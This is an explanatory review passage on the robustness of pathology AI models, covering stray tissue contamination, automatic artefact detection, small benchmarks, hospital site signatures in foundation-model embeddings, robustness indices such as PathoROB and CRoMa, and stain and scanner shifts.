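The foundation models were more robust than the convolutional networks, but the gains levelled off beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, and models with over a billion did no better. Size also helped little in a second test, where the researchers kept whole clusters of similar tiles out of training. Compared with the ordinary split, average AUC fell by 0.02 on one collection and by 0.23 on another, where the ordinary split had put the same patients in both training and test data. The benchmark did not cover folds, bubbles or stray tissue.

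### Tissue from another patient

Foreign tissue is less common than dust or blur. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys that found it on up to 3% of slides, in pieces averaging about 1 square millimetre. About 13% of the pieces looked like tumour, but only 0.4% carried a high risk of misdiagnosis. Pathologists learn early in their training to recognise and ignore such fragments.

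To test whether models also ignore foreign tissue, the researchers trained four attention-based models. Three used placenta slides: one detected a disease of the small arteries (decidual arteriopathy), one estimated the length of the pregnancy, and one sorted slides into three kinds of lesion or none. The fourth detected cancer in prostate needle biopsies. The foreign tissue came from nine slides, each of a different tissue, including bladder, blood, colon and umbilical cord. The researchers added the embeddings of randomly chosen foreign tiles to the patient's list without changing the patient's own tiles. A dose of 10% means ten foreign tiles for every hundred of the patient's.

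All the evidence for the right diagnosis was therefore still there. It doesn't protect the result, because foreign tiles gain attention at the expense of the patient's own. If $z$ is the slide's original representation, adding $m$ foreign tiles with embedding $h_f$ and score $s_f$ gives

$$z' = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\,h_f, \qquad \alpha = \frac{m\,e^{s_f}}{m\,e^{s_f} + \sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the foreign tissue. Take a healthy biopsy of 1,000 tiles with equal scores, and assume that the final classifier is linear, so that log-odds mix in the same proportions as the embeddings. The biopsy alone has log-odds of −2, a cancer probability of 0.12. Ten foreign tiles would, on their own, have log-odds of +6. If their scores are the same as everyone else's, they get 1% of the attention and the probability rises to 0.13. If their scores are higher by 4, they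 get 35% of the attention and the probability jumps to 0.70.

Placentas often reach the laboratory with loose blood, which a pathologist can tell from a true clot, or thrombus, because a clot has layers. The placenta lesion model wrongly reported a thrombus in 4 cases on the original slides. With 20% blood added, it did so in an average of 26.5 cases over ten runs, and with 70% blood, in 64.2. Yet balanced accuracy fell only from 0.894 to 0.891 with 20% blood, and dropped clearly only at 70%, to 0.60.

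Balanced accuracy detects this failure poorly because it averages the sensitivities for the four classes. Blood did not stop the model from recognising infarcts or real thrombi, so half of the average was unaffected. Precision for thrombus would have exposed the problem. Even so, a fall of 0.003 is suspiciously small. The test set was 15% of 833 placentas, or about 125, and 22.5 newly misclassified slides should lower the average by at least 22.5/(4 × 125), or 0.045. The reported figures are consistent only if many of those slides were already misclassified in some other way, or if the model improved elsewhere, for instance by finding real thrombi that it had missed before. The paper's abstract also contradicts its results, because it attributes missed thrombi to blood instead of false ones.

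Something similar happened with the length of pregnancy. At a dose of 30% bladder tissue, the average error rose from 1.66 to 6.87 weeks, while R², the usual measure of fit, fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. The estimates had all shifted by a similar amount, and according to the researchers their R² depends mainly on the order of the cases. (For a smaller error of 2.37 weeks, the abstract gives a dose of 10% and the results section gives 5%.)

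The artery model was sensitive to much smaller amounts of stray tissue. One prostate tile per hundred lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.69, and ten per hundred brought it almost to chance. Bladder and small bowel caused false alarms, while prostate and blood caused missed disease.

In the prostate model, random bladder tiles at a dose of 10% raised the number of false positives from 20 of 314 healthy cases to 51. The researchers then picked the ten tiles of the bladder slide that received the most attention and added them to every healthy case. The model called 306 of 316 cases cancer, or 97%. They give the area of the ten tiles as 0.033 square millimetres, about a thirtieth of an average stray fragment. (At the tile size and magnification they describe, it would be nearer 0.14, which is still small.)

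The 97% is a worst case, because real fragments are not selected for how much attention they attract. The ten tiles also showed a low-grade bladder tumour, so the model was responding to real tumour tissue, though from the wrong organ. Each kind of foreign tissue came from one slide, and the embeddings came from networks trained on everyday photographs. A pathology foundation model may separate organs better, but that would help only if the aggregator gave low scores to tissue from other organs. An aggregator trained only on prostate tissue has not been trained to do that.

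High attention did not always cause errors. The pregnancy model gave umbilical cord a lot of attention, but its estimates hardly changed. However, Irmakci and colleagues cite a pancreatic cancer model whose only false positive among 34 test slides came from stomach tissue that the needle had picked up on its way.

### Detecting artefacts automatically

Software can check a slide for artefacts before a diagnostic model processes it. The software must first separate tissue from bare glass, and this step can fail. Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) warn in *SCOUT* that high average accuracy can hide failures on pale tissue and small fragments. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) describes a common method based on colour saturation that kept the ink on heavily marked slides and discarded ordinary tissue.

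GrandQC, the detector that Borrecho and colleagues used, has two networks. One finds the tissue, and the other labels each tissue pixel as clean or as a type of artefact, such as a fold, blur, bubble or pen mark. Weng and colleagues trained the second network on 420 slides with hand-drawn outlines. Its Dice score for clean tissue was 0.92 to 0.94 on 318 test slides with artefacts that a technician had produced on purpose. Masking the flagged areas also removed all the false tumour calls that artefacts had caused in other models, in 7 of 33 benign colon regions and 18 of 105 benign lung regions. Masking can't reveal what lies under an artefact, so Weng and colleagues suggest sending slides with large masked areas to a pathologist.

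In *HistoART*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration fine-tuned a foundation model called UNI to classify whole tiles as artefact or clean tissue. They reported an AUC of 0.995.

Both methods need labelled examples. Prototype learning, which Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026) present in *The APL Doesn't Fall Far from the Tree*, does without them by assuming that artefacts have unusual embeddings:

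1. It ranks all tiles by three measures of how unusual their embeddings are, and selects those in the top 1% on at least two.
2. It groups the selected tiles into clusters and averages each cluster into an artefact prototype. It makes tissue prototypes from ordinary tiles in a similar way.
3. It labels a tile as an artefact if the tile is clearly more similar to an artefact prototype than to any tissue prototype, and trains a simple classifier on these labels.

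On 15 ovarian cancer slides from one hospital, prototype learning had an AUC of 0.90, against 0.91 for HistoART and 0.66 for GrandQC. It was best at finding blur, dark spots and pen marks. All three methods did badly on folds and blood, as measured by average precision. A perfect detector would score 1 on this measure, and guessing would score below 0.01 here. HistoART had the best scores, 0.29 for folds and 0.25 for blood, while prototype learning scored 0.05 and 0.04. Blood and folds were rare on these slides, which makes high precision difficult. On slides from several hospitals, where blood was more common, prototype learning's average precision for blood was 0.59, although its overall AUC dropped to 0.84.

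Folds are hard to detect partly because some healthy tissue looks folded. Koparir, Gencer and Sengur (2026), in *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides*, trained fold detectors on images of five organs and reached about 99% accuracy when all five were in the training data. When they trained on four organs and tested on the fifth, the results were worst for small intestine. The detector still found 98.6% of the folds there, but it correctly classified only 24% of the clean images. The intestine's lining is naturally folded, which may explain many of the false alarms.

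A more serious weakness is that unusual tissue can look like an artefact. Prototype learning flagged dead tissue, which can be part of a tumour, and HistoART flagged fat. GrandQC mistook the dark pigment of some melanomas for air bubbles. It also reported pen marks on 83.5% of slides in the Portuguese laboratory, although nobody had written on any of them. Some of the supposed marks were burnt tissue edges or surgical ink. Most were tiny, and only 58 of the 544 slides had more than 1% of their tissue flagged as pen marks.

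Unlike folds and blur, stray tissue can be sharp and well stained. Neither GrandQC nor HistoART has a class for tissue from another patient. Irmakci and colleagues doubt that a separate detector would solve this. It would have to recognise every organ and disease without rejecting rare variants of the disease in question, and a model that good would make the single-purpose model unnecessary. They recommend cleaner laboratory work, keeping a pathologist involved, and testing each model against the contaminants it is likely to meet.

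### How few slides the comparisons rest on

Rankings of these detectors are less certain than they look. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, rebuilt a published detector that learns to reconstruct clean tissue and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. They tested it on the usual 24 slides of a public benchmark. Four of those slides held 70% of the annotated artefact pixels. If slide $i$ has annotated area $a_i$, the effective number of slides is

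$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

which would be 24 if all the areas were equal. Here it was 6.2. The uncertainty interval for a single F1 score was nearly 0.4 wide, so the benchmark could not establish whether the rebuilt detector was better than GrandQC. A smaller claim did hold up. One addition to the training method raised F1 from 0.673 to 0.688, and a second training run confirmed the gain. It was detectable because both versions faced the same slides, which cancels most of the variation between slides.

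The same caution applies to the detectors above. On the 15 ovarian slides, the intervals for average precision over all artefacts were 0.60 to 0.86 for prototype learning and 0.54 to 0.83 for HistoART, so it is unclear which is better. HistoART's original AUC of 0.995 had an interval of 0.994 to 0.995, but its 10,258 test tiles came from only ten slides, and an interval that narrow probably doesn't account for the differences between slides.

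Moutselos and Maglogiannis also found that the choice of pixels to score can favour some artefacts over others. An artefact detector has to be restricted to tissue, and the filter they used for this removed 41% of the annotated blur but under 3% of the annotated bubbles, because blur weakens the colour and brightness that the filter uses to recognise tissue. Missing the removed blur therefore doesn't lower a detector's score.

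### Removing flawed slides from a test set

Developers also inflate a diagnostic model's results when they remove flawed slides from its test set. Suppose 120 of 1,000 cancers are on badly flawed slides, and a model finds 95% of the cancers on good slides and 70% of those on flawed ones. Its sensitivity is 92% over all the slides, but 95% if the flawed ones are removed. The clinic will see 95% only if it rejects the same slides. That figure is then correct for the slides the model reads, but the 120 patients whose cancers are on the rejected slides still need a result.

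If the filter also misclassifies dead or heavily pigmented tissue as damage, it removes certain tumours from the test set, and the results don't show how the model performs on them.

Homeyer and colleagues accept that some images are unusable, but note that many fall between usable and unusable. They recommend deciding which images the model is meant to handle before collecting any, and keeping all artefacts and atypical cases within that range. One way to do this is to take every case from a fixed period, such as a year, at the point in the laboratory's routine where the model would run. The test slides then go through any quality checks that come before the model in practice.

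## What pathology models learn about the hospital

A model can greatly improve its training accuracy by using a hospital's site signature as a shortcut. Suppose hospital A, a cancer centre, supplies 90 malignant and 10 benign slides to a training set, and hospital B supplies 10 malignant and 90 benign. A model that identifies only the hospital, and labels every slide from A malignant and every slide from B benign, is right on 180 of the 200 slides. If each hospital later sends equal numbers of malignant and benign slides, the model's accuracy falls to 50%.

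A model can combine the hospital with what the tissue shows. In this training set, coming from hospital A multiplies the odds of malignancy by 9, and coming from hospital B divides them by 9. If the tissue on a slide from B would alone justify a 90% probability of cancer (odds of 9 to 1), a model that treats the hospital as separate evidence lowers that probability to 50%. This estimate is statistically correct only while the hospitals keep sending the same mix of patients. The patients most at risk are those who are unusual for their hospital, in this case people with cancer at hospital B.

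### Site signatures in a public archive

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour slides and genetic data from many hospitals, on which researchers often both train and test their models. For each of six cancers, they trained a convolutional network to identify the hospital that had supplied a slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network given only the patients' recorded clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so known differences between the patients explain little of the slide-trained networks' accuracy.

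Howard and colleagues then asked how much these signatures inflate other results. They trained networks to predict 58 features, including tumour grade, gene mutations and survival. They compared the usual data split, in which slides from one hospital could appear in both the training and the test data, with a stricter split that kept all of a hospital's slides in one or the other. AUC was 0.069 lower on average with the stricter split, and 20 of the 56 features that the networks could predict with the usual split were no longer detectable.

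The losses were uneven. In breast cancer, the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, no better than guessing, but the networks told lobular from ductal cancer, the two main types, almost as well as before. Pathologists distinguish those types by looking at the tissue, whereas ancestry varies greatly between hospitals because they serve different populations.

One hospital shows the mechanism at work. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides whose patients were mostly of African ancestry. Networks that had seen Chicago slides in training wrongly assigned African ancestry to tissue from its European patients more often than networks that had not. (The comparison rests on 20 patients, only three of them European.)

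The stricter test can remove real biology along with shortcuts. If a link between tissue and outcome exists at only one hospital, a model trained elsewhere can't learn it. A model may also score lower at an unfamiliar hospital even if it never used a shortcut.

A network's features can reveal which institution a slide came from, even if the network has had no medical training. *Biased data, biased AI* describes a test on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on images of everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network of the same design, trained to classify cancers on TCGA slides, reached 86%.

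*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine foundation models and found that they still pick up differences between hospitals, despite learning from far more slides. A linear classifier on the embeddings could tell two Dutch hospitals apart almost perfectly. For most of the models, it could also identify which of five contributors a lung cancer slide came from with over 90% accuracy. The newer models, which do better on diagnostic tasks, generally had stronger hospital signatures.

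The signature also affected which tiles the models treated as similar. Kömen and colleagues measured distances from one tumour tile and found that healthy tiles from the same hospital were about as close as tumour tiles from the other hospital.

### The Robustness Index

The Robustness Index quantifies this kind of comparison. It takes one tile, called the anchor, and finds the $k$ tiles with the most similar embeddings. It then checks whether each of these neighbours shares the anchor's tissue class and whether it shares the anchor's hospital. For example, if the anchor is a tumour tile from hospital A and $k$ is 10, it checks whether each of the 10 nearest tiles is also a tumour tile and whether it also comes from hospital A.

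| Neighbour | Number | Shares with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 6 | class and hospital |
| Tumour, hospital B | 1 | class only |
| Healthy, hospital A | 2 | hospital only |
| Healthy, hospital B | 1 | neither |

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) proposed the original version of the index, which divides the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same hospital. In this example, that is 7/8, or 0.875. The later version, from the PathoROB benchmark, leaves out neighbours that share both properties or neither, because they don't show whether tissue or hospital brought them close. That leaves one tumour tile from B and two healthy tiles from A, so the index is 1/3, or 0.33.

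Write $b$ for the number of neighbours that share both, $t$ for those that share only the tissue class and $h$ for those that share only the hospital, each added up over all anchors. Then

$$R_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{b+t}{b+h}, \qquad R_{\text{PathoROB}} = \frac{t}{t+h}.$$

The ratio has no upper limit, while the PathoROB version runs from 0 to 1. For the same neighbours, the ratio is above 1 exactly when the PathoROB version is above 0.5, since both mean that $t$ is larger than $h$. A value of 0.9 therefore means that the hospital outweighs the tissue if it is the ratio, but that the tissue clearly outweighs the hospital if it is the PathoROB version.

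The ratio can also make a large imbalance look small, because $b$ is in both the numerator and the denominator and pulls the result towards 1. With $b = 40$, $t = 2$ and $h = 7$, the ratio is 0.89 and the PathoROB version is 0.22. Ratios from different studies may not be comparable either, because the result depends on $k$, the number of neighbours. De Jong and colleagues used 50, while *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25.

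De Jong and colleagues calculated the ratio for ten foundation models on 2,000 tiles, covering five cancers from five TCGA contributors. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

They also traced wrong diagnoses to the signature. They used a classifier that gives each tile the most common class among its nearest neighbours, so they could see which neighbours had caused an error. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, which all five contributors had supplied. If the hospital made no difference, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own hospital, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

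### What PathoROB found

The Berlin and Amsterdam groups behind these two studies then worked together on *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. *Nature Communications* published the work in June 2026. All 20 foundation models they tested had robustness deficits. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the preprint's index values ran from 0.463 to 0.877. At the lower end, more than half of the informative neighbours matched the anchor's hospital instead of its tissue. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

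BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one diagnostic error it describes, a classifier trained on the embeddings confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue. This is the same failure as in the opening example of the cancer at hospital B. In the PathoROB experiments, choosing a more robust foundation model and correcting the embeddings afterwards made such errors considerably less likely but did not eliminate them. Retraining may also help. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports higher index values for every model it covers, converging towards 0.9.

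Developers now use PathoROB scores to promote their models. BIFOLD mentions Atlas 2, a model released in January 2026 by Aignostics, a company that also helped build the benchmark. So it matters whether the index compares models fairly.

### A margin for every tile

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) show that the index often leaves out most of the data. If all of an anchor's neighbours share both its class and its hospital, $t$ and $h$ are both zero, and the anchor adds nothing to the total. They recalculated the index for 20 foundation models on Camelyon, the PathoROB dataset of lymph-node tissue from two Dutch hospitals. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of the 20,400 tiles contributed to the score. Each model's score is therefore based on a different selection of tiles, which readers can't tell from the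 score alone.

The cause is the way PathoROB chooses $k$. For each model, it finds the value at which a nearest-neighbour classifier best recognises the tissue, then takes the median across models. Tiles of the same class from the same hospital are the easiest neighbours to classify by, which favours a small $k$. On Camelyon, $k$ was 11, but the first neighbour that shares only the class or only the hospital typically came at about rank 149. On the two other PathoROB datasets that Grisi and colleagues examined most closely, $k$ was 61 and 71, and at least 67% of the tiles contributed for every model.

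Their alternative is the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa. It searches outwards from each tile until it has found the five nearest tiles that share only the class and the five nearest that share only the hospital, however far away they are. Let $d_t$ be the average distance to the first five and $d_h$ the average distance to the second five. The tile's margin is

$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_h - d_t}{d_h + d_t}.$$

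If a tumour tile is at an average distance of 0.20 from tumour tiles from another hospital and 0.30 from healthy tiles from the same hospital, its margin is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.30 + 0.20), or 0.20. A positive margin means that tissue matters more than hospital around that tile, and a negative margin means the reverse. The margin lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying all of a model's distances by the same number doesn't change it.

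Each tile has its own margin, so a model has a distribution of margins. Grisi and colleagues summarise it by the median, the share of tiles with margins at or below zero, and the mean of the worst tenth. These are some of their results on Camelyon.

| Model | Median margin | Tiles at or below zero | Mean of worst tenth | PathoROB index | Tiles behind the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 | 0.81 | 31% |
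| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 | 0.66 | 36% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 | 0.48 | 20% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 | 0.66 | 17% |
| UNI | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Hibou-L | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 | 0.01 | 12% |

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, so they look equally robust on a typical tile. But the hospital matters at least as much as the tissue for about 2,600 tiles with Virchow2 and about 4,600 with CONCH. CONCH's worst cases are also worse. At a margin of −0.11, the misleading tiles from the same hospital are about 80% as far away as the matching tissue from the other hospital, compared with two thirds as far at −0.20.

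The median hid this difference, but the PathoROB index had already separated the two models, with scores of 0.81 and 0.66. CRoMa adds little for ranking models in general, because its ranking on Camelyon correlates at 0.95 with that of the index. It does offer a way to find the particular tiles on which a model is fragile, but Grisi and colleagues have not yet shown that those tiles form a recognisable group, such as one subtype of tumour.

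The median margins were generally higher on the other two datasets, and the ranking of the models was similar. On all three datasets, the mean of the worst tenth was negative for every model. Training on pathology images did not guarantee robustness. DINOv2-B, a model trained on everyday photographs, had a higher median on Camelyon (0.05) than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was the worst at recognising the tissue.

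Some foundation models produce one embedding for a whole slide instead of one for each tile. Grisi and colleagues tested four of these models on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. Only PRISM had a clearly positive median, at 0.26. MOOZY was slightly better than PRISM at recognising cancer, but its median was −0.02.

### Knowing the hospital and using it

A tile can have a negative margin and still be classified correctly. With Hibou-L on Camelyon, the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 99.3% of tiles, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same embeddings recognised tumour with a balanced accuracy of 97%. Nearly all of a tile's closest neighbours shared both its hospital and its class, so comparing it with tiles from the same hospital usually gave the right answer. This would no longer work if the classifier had no tumour tiles from that hospital.

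A simplified linear classifier makes the distinction clear. Suppose an embedding contains one number $u$ that describes the tissue and another, $v$, that identifies the hospital, and the classifier computes

$$\text{score} = \alpha u + \beta v.$$

Anyone can identify the hospital from $v$, whatever the classifier does. The classifier uses this information only if $\beta$ is not zero, and training is unlikely to make $\beta$ large unless the hospital helps predict the label.

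De Jong and colleagues doubt that developers can later remove the hospital's influence from a foundation model without bias, even if one accepts the argument that such models should record the hospital because they are meant to capture every difference between images. Hospitals treat different patients, so the numbers that describe the hospital probably also contain information about the disease. In the simplified classifier, $u$ and $v$ would overlap, and deleting $v$ would delete part of $u$.

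To find out whether a prediction uses the hospital, researchers can vary how well the hospital predicts the label in training. They measure the association with Cramér's $V$, which is 0 when class and hospital are independent and 1 when one determines the other. For two classes and two hospitals,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{M}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}},$$

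where $M$ is the number of slides and the sum runs over the four combinations of class and hospital. In the opening example, independence would put 50 slides in each combination, and every actual count differs from that by 40. So $\chi^2$ is 4 × 40²/50 = 128, and $V$ is the square root of 128/200, which is 0.8.

In an extreme form of this test, Kömen and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to detect tumour in tiles from the two Dutch hospitals. In the most biased training set, all the tumour tiles came from one hospital and all the healthy tiles from the other, and the test set reversed this pairing. Accuracy fell from above 90% with balanced training data to below 50%. A classifier that used only the hospital signature would have scored 0%. The drop therefore proves that the classifiers used the signature, but it is larger than should be expected in a clinic. The newer models did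 slightly better, even though the hospital was easier to identify from their embeddings.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a fairer test on whole slides. They kept the test slides balanced throughout, so that a model using only the hospital would score 50%, and raised $V$ in the training data from 0 to 1 in five steps without changing the number of training slides. They tested six foundation models on four datasets, one each of skin tumours, lymph nodes, breast cancer types and lung cancer types. Each dataset had two classes and two hospitals. They trained two aggregators on top of each foundation model, the attention-based one from Ilse and colleagues and the more complex TransMIL.

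Across models and datasets, balanced accuracy fell as $V$ rose. The drop was substantial for most combinations, so the signature in the tile embeddings does affect the diagnosis of the whole slide. However, CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on images together with text, remained robust at high $V$ on the breast cancer slides.

To summarise each series of tests, Carretero and colleagues calculate the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against $V$, which is the average balanced accuracy over the whole range. With the attention-based aggregator, these averages were:

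| Model | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4% | 79.1% | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| KEEP | 82.0% | 54.8% | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| Virchow2 | 88.6% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| UNI2 | 87.6% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| H-optimus-1 | 81.9% | 56.2% | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| KAIKO | 82.8% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 63.0% |

The choice of aggregator made a small difference. The attention-based one did better for five of the six models, and by 1.2 percentage points on average across all six.

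These averages mix a model's general accuracy with its reliance on the hospital. A model that stays at 70% throughout has the same average as one that falls steadily from 90% to 50%, although only the second relies on the hospital. KEEP's embeddings were among the least dominated by the hospital, so its 54.8% on lymph nodes may instead reflect trouble finding small tumours. The gap between CONCH and Virchow2 on lymph nodes is also surprising, because the two had the same median margin on Camelyon and Virchow2 had the milder worst tenth. Differences in magnification and general accuracy could explain the gap, but it is still a reason not to choose a model for whole slides by its tile margins alone.

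PathoROB measures the damage as the average percentage drop in accuracy, which has a similar weakness. Grisi and colleagues point out that a fall from 95% to 79% and a fall from 60% to 50% are both drops of about 17%. In a two-class task, the first fall removes about a third of the model's accuracy above chance, and the second removes all of it. They therefore divide the loss by the model's initial accuracy above chance. On this scale, averaged over all values of $V$, the four whole-slide models lost between 6.5% (MOOZY) and 24.5% (Prov-GigaPath) when tested on familiar hospitals.

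They used the same scale to check whether the margins predict this kind of harm. For the 20 tile models, a higher median margin went with a smaller loss, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on familiar hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. (Several of the 20 are versions of the same model, so they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.)

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), a study of blood-cell images, is compatible with this result, although it seems to contradict it. The study reports that linear classifiers could identify the scanner from the embeddings of all 11 models tested with at least 99% accuracy, but that this accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.09) with how much a model's performance fell on other datasets. A linear classifier can find even a very faint signature, so all 11 models scored close to 100%, and the differences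 between their scores were too small to explain much about robustness. A margin depends on how prominent the signature is compared with the tissue, which varies much more between models. The blood-cell study also measured performance on new data in general, while Grisi and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut.

Carretero and colleagues also tried to remove the signature with ComBat, a standard correction from genetics. It estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the embeddings, then undoes both. ComBat lowered the average balanced accuracy in 34 of 48 combinations of model, aggregator and dataset and raised it in the other 14, with a mean change of −0.63 percentage points. It helped in 9 of 12 combinations on lymph nodes, by up to 7.8 points, but hurt in 11 of 12 on breast cancer, by up to 8.5.

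One likely reason is the overlap between hospital and diagnosis that worries de Jong and colleagues. When 90% of one hospital's slides are malignant and 90% of the other's are benign, much of the difference between the hospitals is the difference between malignant and benign tissue, so a correction that makes the hospitals look alike can remove that difference too. ComBat is designed to preserve biological differences, but when $V$ is 1, no calculation on the training slides can separate them from hospital differences.

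The harm a signature does in practice depends on $V$ in real training data. In the four datasets Carretero and colleagues collected, the slide counts give a $V$ of only 0.03 to 0.07 before they manipulated the training sets. A model trained on all of those slides would have gained almost nothing from recognising the hospital. But they had chosen pairs of hospitals that each supplied both classes, and other labels are spread much less evenly across hospitals. In the TCGA breast cancer slides that Howard and colleagues studied, ancestry, tumour subtype, mutations in the gene TP53 and three-year survival without progression all differed significantly between hospitals. Howard and colleagues recommend that researchers report how the label varies across hospitals and, if it varies, never test a model on slides from a hospital that supplied its training slides.

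## The same tissue with a different stain or scanner

Two hospitals usually differ in their patients, their scanners, and how their laboratories cut and stain tissue. If a model does worse at one hospital, any of these differences could be the cause, and the comparison alone can't show which.

Differences between hospitals in a model's embeddings may come largely from their scanners. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, ran a clustering algorithm on Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. The clusters matched the hospitals moderately well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match), but were unrelated to whether a tile showed cancer (0.00). In a two-dimensional plot, tiles from the three hospitals with the same scanner model formed a single cloud, while the other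 two hospitals, each with a different scanner model, formed separate clouds. This doesn't prove that the scanners separated the clouds, because those two hospitals may also stain their slides differently.

### Rescanning and restaining

Researchers isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same glass slide on several machines. The patient, section and stain stay the same, so any change in a model's output comes from the scanning. To isolate the stain's effect, they cut neighbouring sections from one block, send them to different laboratories for staining, and scan them all on one machine. This control is looser because neighbouring sections show the same structures but not exactly the same cells.

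The public dataset PLISM combines both designs, with 46 tissue types, 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports a matching test on it. For each tile, the researchers searched 256 candidates from another scanner or another stain for the same spot in the tissue, picking the one with the most similar embedding. Depending on the foundation model, this found the right tile in 75% to 98% of cases across scanners and 56% to 83% across stains, compared with 0.4% for guessing. Neighbouring sections contain different cells, which must account for some of the gap between scanners and stains, so the test doesn't establish that stains disturb the embeddings more than scanners do.

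Early experiments did not always keep the tissue constant. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, used 200 breast cancers from one Dutch hospital, 50 for each of four scanners. Experts had marked the mitoses (dividing cells) on the images from three of the scanners. Detectors trained and tested on the same scanner had an average F1 of 0.683. On a different scanner, the average was 0.359 according to the text, which matches the individual results, although the abstract gives 0.325. The worst combination scored 0.138. Aubreville attributes the loss purely to the scanner, but each scanner had different patients and only ten test images. Even so, the cases all came from one hospital, and chance differences between its patients probably can't explain a loss of almost half.

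In *Mind the Gap*, Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022) used true rescans of 44 skin tumours from dogs, made on five scanners. They trained a network to outline tumour on images from one scanner and measured how well its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either). The overlap ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 and was lowest on the scanner that had supplied the training images, so unfamiliar images can't explain all of the difference between scanners. Some scanners may produce images on which tumour is easier to outline, but the test set had only nine tumours. The smaller effect is unsurprising because the network worked at 4 µm per pixel, where differences in sharpness between scanners largely disappear, while a mitosis detector depends on much finer detail.

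### Fourteen models on five scanners

Thiringer and colleagues ran a much larger rescanning experiment, using one slide from each of 384 breast cancer patients at one Stockholm hospital. They used a Grundium Ocus20, a Grundium Ocus40, a Philips scanner and, as a control, two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model. They brought all the images to the same physical resolution before cutting them into tiles, and compared 13 pathology models and a ResNet, a convolutional network trained on everyday photographs.

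They first averaged the tile embeddings of each slide and measured the cosine distance between two scans of the same slide,

$$d = 1 - \frac{h_1 \cdot h_2}{\lVert h_1\rVert\,\lVert h_2\rVert},$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the averaged embeddings from the two scanners. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction. It was smallest for the ResNet and for CONCH and CONCHv1.5, the two models trained on images together with text, and largest for UNI and its successor UNI2-h.

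The ResNet's good result is misleading because the model places all slides close together. A distance of 0.02 between two scans of the same slide is harmless if different patients are 0.30 apart, but serious if they are 0.03 apart. A second test accounts for this by taking each slide on one scanner, finding the most similar slide on another, and checking whether the two are the same slide. Between the Ocus20 and the Philips, CONCHv1.5 matched 81.8% of slides correctly and Phikon-v2 matched 25.8%. Guessing among the 384 slides would match 0.3%, so even Phikon-v2 preserves a good deal about the patient, though it matched about three quarters of the slides to someone else's tumour. The ResNet ranked near the bottom. Between the two Hamamatsu machines, every model was almost perfect.

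Larger and newer models were not reliably more stable. UNI2-h did not consistently improve on UNI, and Virchow2 was about as sensitive as Virchow or more sensitive. H0-mini, a small model that its developers trained to imitate the much larger H-Optimus-0 and to resist changes in stain or scanner, was often more stable than H-Optimus-0.

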